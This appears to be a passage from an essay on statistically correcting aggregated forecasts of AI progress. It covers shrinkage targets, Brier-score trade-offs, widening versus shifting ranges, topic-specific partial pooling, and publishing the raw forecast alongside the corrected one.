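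**Vague wording.** *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use. When a question is vague, it is better to forecast each reading separately and weight the forecasts by how likely each reading is. Vagueness doesn't justify moving a forecast towards 50%. Suppose someone gives AI a 30% chance of solving a famous problem by 2027 if publishing a proof is enough, and 2% if the proof must also win a prize. If there is a 60% chance that the question's judges will require the prize, the forecast should be about 13% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%).

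### What to shrink towards

Once an aggregator decides that a forecast is too sure, it has to choose a target as well as an amount:

new log odds = target log odds + c × (old log odds − target log odds).

The forecast is unchanged when c = 1 and becomes the target when c = 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that AI will reach some benchmark score within a year. The table shows the result of moving that forecast halfway (c = 0.5) to each of three targets.

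| Target | Target probability | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ignorance | 50% | 15% |
| How often past scores rose that much in a year | 1% | 1.7% |
| What last year's growth would imply | 80% | 26% |

All three corrections shrink the forecast by the same amount, yet one lowers it and another raises it almost ninefold.

Moving forecasts toward 50% makes sense only if someone with no information would think yes and no equally likely. In the Phoenix example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, the base rate of rain is 10%, so a 40% forecast is already bold, and moving it halfway to 50% would take it even further from the base rate.

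Base rates for AI progress depend on which past cases the forecaster counts. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years after 2000, a rate of about 4% a year. The expert panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one or help substantially by the end of 2027, which is also about 4% a year. Shrinking the forecast towards this base rate would have left it almost unchanged. But the base rate describes human mathematicians, and AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks were rising quickly. Shrinking towards a rate based on that trend would have raised the forecast.

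Correcting a forecast of a quantity also requires a reference value. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) moves the forecast towards or away from the average expected before anyone has specific information. When the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete by the end of 2026, the record was 1.5 hours and the median forecast was 3.4. Moving that forecast halfway towards no change, in ratio terms, gives 2.3 hours, which AI had already passed before the survey closed. Moving it halfway towards the earlier growth trend gives 3.7 to 5 hours.

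The trend is probably the better default for AI benchmarks. Across all subjects in the 2022 tournament, even the participants' median forecast did not beat a simple continuation of the trend. A trend is a poor target if the quantity is about to reach a limit, such as a maximum score of 100%, or if there are only two or three past values to extend.

### How far to move

Suppose forecasters give a 3% chance to each of twenty AI milestones. The table shows the average Brier score (lower is better) if an aggregator leaves the forecasts unchanged, raises them all to 8%, or raises them all to 20%.

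| Milestones that happen | Left at 3% | Raised to 8% | Raised to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 0.160 |

If one of the twenty milestones happens, raising the forecasts from 3% to 20% worsens the score from 0.048 to 0.070. If four happen, it improves the score from 0.189 to 0.160. A correction improves the score when the share of milestones that happen is closer to the new probability than to the old one. The midpoint between 3% and 20% is 11.5%, so raising the forecasts to 20% helps only if at least three of the twenty happen.

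Nobody knows how many milestones will happen, but the aggregator can average over the possibilities. If it assigns a 70% chance to the forecasters being calibrated and a 30% chance to their 3% events really happening 20% of the time, the best forecast is about 8% (0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 20%). This scores almost as well as a 3% forecast if one milestone happens, and captures half of the possible gain if four do. If one advance in AI caused all four, they are not much more evidence than a single surprise, so they would be weak grounds for going straight to 20%.

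### Widening a range or moving it

For dates and quantities, overprecision and directional bias need different corrections, even when they cause the same number of misses. Suppose a panel forecasts when many milestones will arrive, and each 80% range runs from ten years before its median to ten years after. With normal distributions, the outcomes would fall as follows.

| What is wrong | Arrive before the range | Arrive within it | Arrive after it |
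|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| The ranges should be twice as wide | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| The medians are ten years too late | 50% | 49% | 1% |

Coverage is almost the same in the last two rows, but using the wrong correction leads to serious errors. If the medians are ten years too late, doubling the ranges raises coverage to 90%, but 90% of milestones still arrive before the median date, so anyone who plans around the median would almost always be late. If the ranges are too narrow, moving them ten years earlier lowers coverage from 48% to 40%.

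Widening the range by a ratio works better for quantities that grow by percentages. A revenue forecast of $16 billion with a range of $10 billion to $26 billion allows for an error of about 1.6-fold each way. Doubling the width on a logarithmic scale makes that about 2.6-fold, or roughly $6 billion to $41 billion. The AI Digest forecasters' median for AI companies' revenue in 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, so the wider range would have contained the result but would still have been centred far too low.

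*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) presents a way to correct whole probability distributions with a single adjustable number, and illustrates it with a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. Fitting one number takes less data than fitting several, which helps when few AI questions have resolved. But there is no record of forecasts and outcomes like that survey's for forecasts about 2040.

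### Separate corrections by topic and horizon

Correcting every forecast with the same rule can make the probabilities inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next twenty years. A rule that turns every 5% into 10% would raise the total from 100% to 200%. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove more generally that if the original and corrected probabilities must both be consistent, a rule based only on the stated number can't change any of them.

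A useful rule therefore has to consider what the forecast is about. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% range assigns 50% to the answer falling inside it and 50% to the answer falling outside. If the range is too narrow, the correction has to lower the first probability and raise the second, even though both are 50%. For dates, an aggregator can keep the total at 100% by correcting the probability that the milestone arrives by each year, instead of the probability that it arrives in that year.

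Kadane and Fischhoff also warn that a correction learned on hard questions may make forecasts worse on easy ones. Le sorted Kalshi trades into 216 groups by six topics, nine horizons and four trade sizes, and found that the correction needed differed between groups. The table gives the correction factors for four of the topics, with trades of all sizes combined. Prices should move away from 50% where the factor is above 1, and towards 50% where it is below 1.

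| Topic | Under an hour | 1 to 2 days | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

These factors alone would raise a 70% price to 83% in a political market a few days before it closes, but lower it to 64% in a weather market in its last hour, so applying the same correction to both would make at least one price less accurate. The full correction also includes a shift towards yes or no.

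Fitting every group separately produces unreliable estimates for small groups. Le calculated that roughly half of the variation between groups was estimation error. A second version of the model therefore uses partial pooling, which moves each topic's correction towards the average for all topics, and moves it further when the data are poor. This reduced the extra factor for politics from 0.156 to 0.107.

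The same method could produce a cautious correction for AI:

AI correction = general correction + w × (correction from AI questions alone − general correction).

The weight w on the estimate from AI questions is V/(V + s²), where V is the variance of the true corrections across topics and s is the standard error of that estimate. Suppose forecasts on all topics need 0.2 added to their log odds, while the estimate from the few resolved AI questions is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.8. If true corrections vary between topics with a standard deviation of 0.4, w is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.64) = 0.2, and the AI correction is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4. A forecast of 5% then becomes 7%, whereas the AI questions alone would have made it 15%. If enough further questions resolved to halve the standard error, and the estimate stayed at 1.2, w would rise to 0.5 and the forecast would become 10%. An aggregator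 could treat short and long horizons within AI the same way, giving each its own correction, pulled towards the one for all AI questions.

There are two obstacles to applying such a model to AI. First, none of Le's six topics is AI, and the model did poorly when a whole topic was missing, although it predicted the factor for a missing group fairly well. Second, the model has not been tested on later questions, and Le calls it an open question whether the patterns last. A fair test would fit the corrections to questions that had resolved by a certain date, freeze them, and compare raw and corrected forecasts on questions that resolved afterwards.

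Such a test can use only outcomes known at the time. Ramdowar's four batches of forecasts overlapped so much that only one earlier outcome was known when the advisors made the last batch, so nobody could have trained a correction on the first three. Longer forecasts make this lack of outcomes worse. A correction for five-year forecasts made in 2026 has to be based on forecasts made in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and it may correct for mistakes that people no longer make.

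### Whether to correct for recent underestimates of AI

AI forecasts should move towards faster progress because different groups have underestimated it at different times. For example, the superforecasters did so on language models, and the expert panel did so on mathematics and software tasks. The habits that Todd noticed in his own forecasts could plausibly explain these errors. As the twenty milestones show, raising very low probabilities slightly does little harm if it proves unnecessary.

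However, forecasters may already have corrected the bias, as Todd believes he has, and an aggregator could then correct it twice. Suppose a panellist would once have said 5%, but now says 10% to allow for having underestimated AI. An aggregator that doubles the odds, as it might have done for the old forecasts, arrives at 18%. A fixed correction would also do the most harm if progress slowed, because it would keep shifting forecasts towards faster progress when they already overestimated it.

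The resolved questions are also too few and too closely related to show how large the correction should be. The right correction might be the 0.4 in the example above, or it might be no correction at all.

A correction learned on benchmarks, which moves forecasts towards more change, may make forecasts on other subjects worse. Nardo checked Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and found that many of its political and cultural errors came from predicting too much change. Kokotajlo expected a bigger surge in AI propaganda than occurred, and more effect on people's political views. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

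Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, but so far most of them have been right to expect little effect on employment. Someone who corrects a forecast of AI's abilities therefore shouldn't apply the same correction to a forecast of jobs or regulation that depends on it.

On balance, the evidence supports a small shift towards faster progress in forecasts of AI's technical abilities more than a year ahead, where the panel did worst. It doesn't support a shift on political questions. Wider ranges are easier to justify for both kinds of question, because the experts' disagreement is a reason to widen them whether the next forecasts turn out too high or too low.

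### Publishing the correction

An aggregator that corrects forecasts should publish the raw forecast, the corrected one and the rule that links them. For example, it might report a raw median of 5% and a corrected forecast of 7%, and explain that it added 0.4 to the log odds of its forecasts on all questions about AI's technical abilities with horizons over a year. Readers can then undo the correction or replace it with their own, and won't correct the forecast twice by accident. Once the questions resolve, anyone can score both versions and see whether the correction helped.

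When a forecast is given as a range, readers need to know whether its width comes from individual uncertainty or from disagreement. Murphy and colleagues make this possible by publishing the pooled range, the spread of the experts' medians and the typical expert's own range. Publishing each question's signs of difficulty on the day it opens would also help researchers test later whether forecasters were overconfident on the questions that had looked hard.

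Whoever combines the forecasts also has to choose the correction rule before the questions resolve. Otherwise, after seeing four of the twenty milestones given a 3% chance happen, they could claim to have favoured 20% all along.
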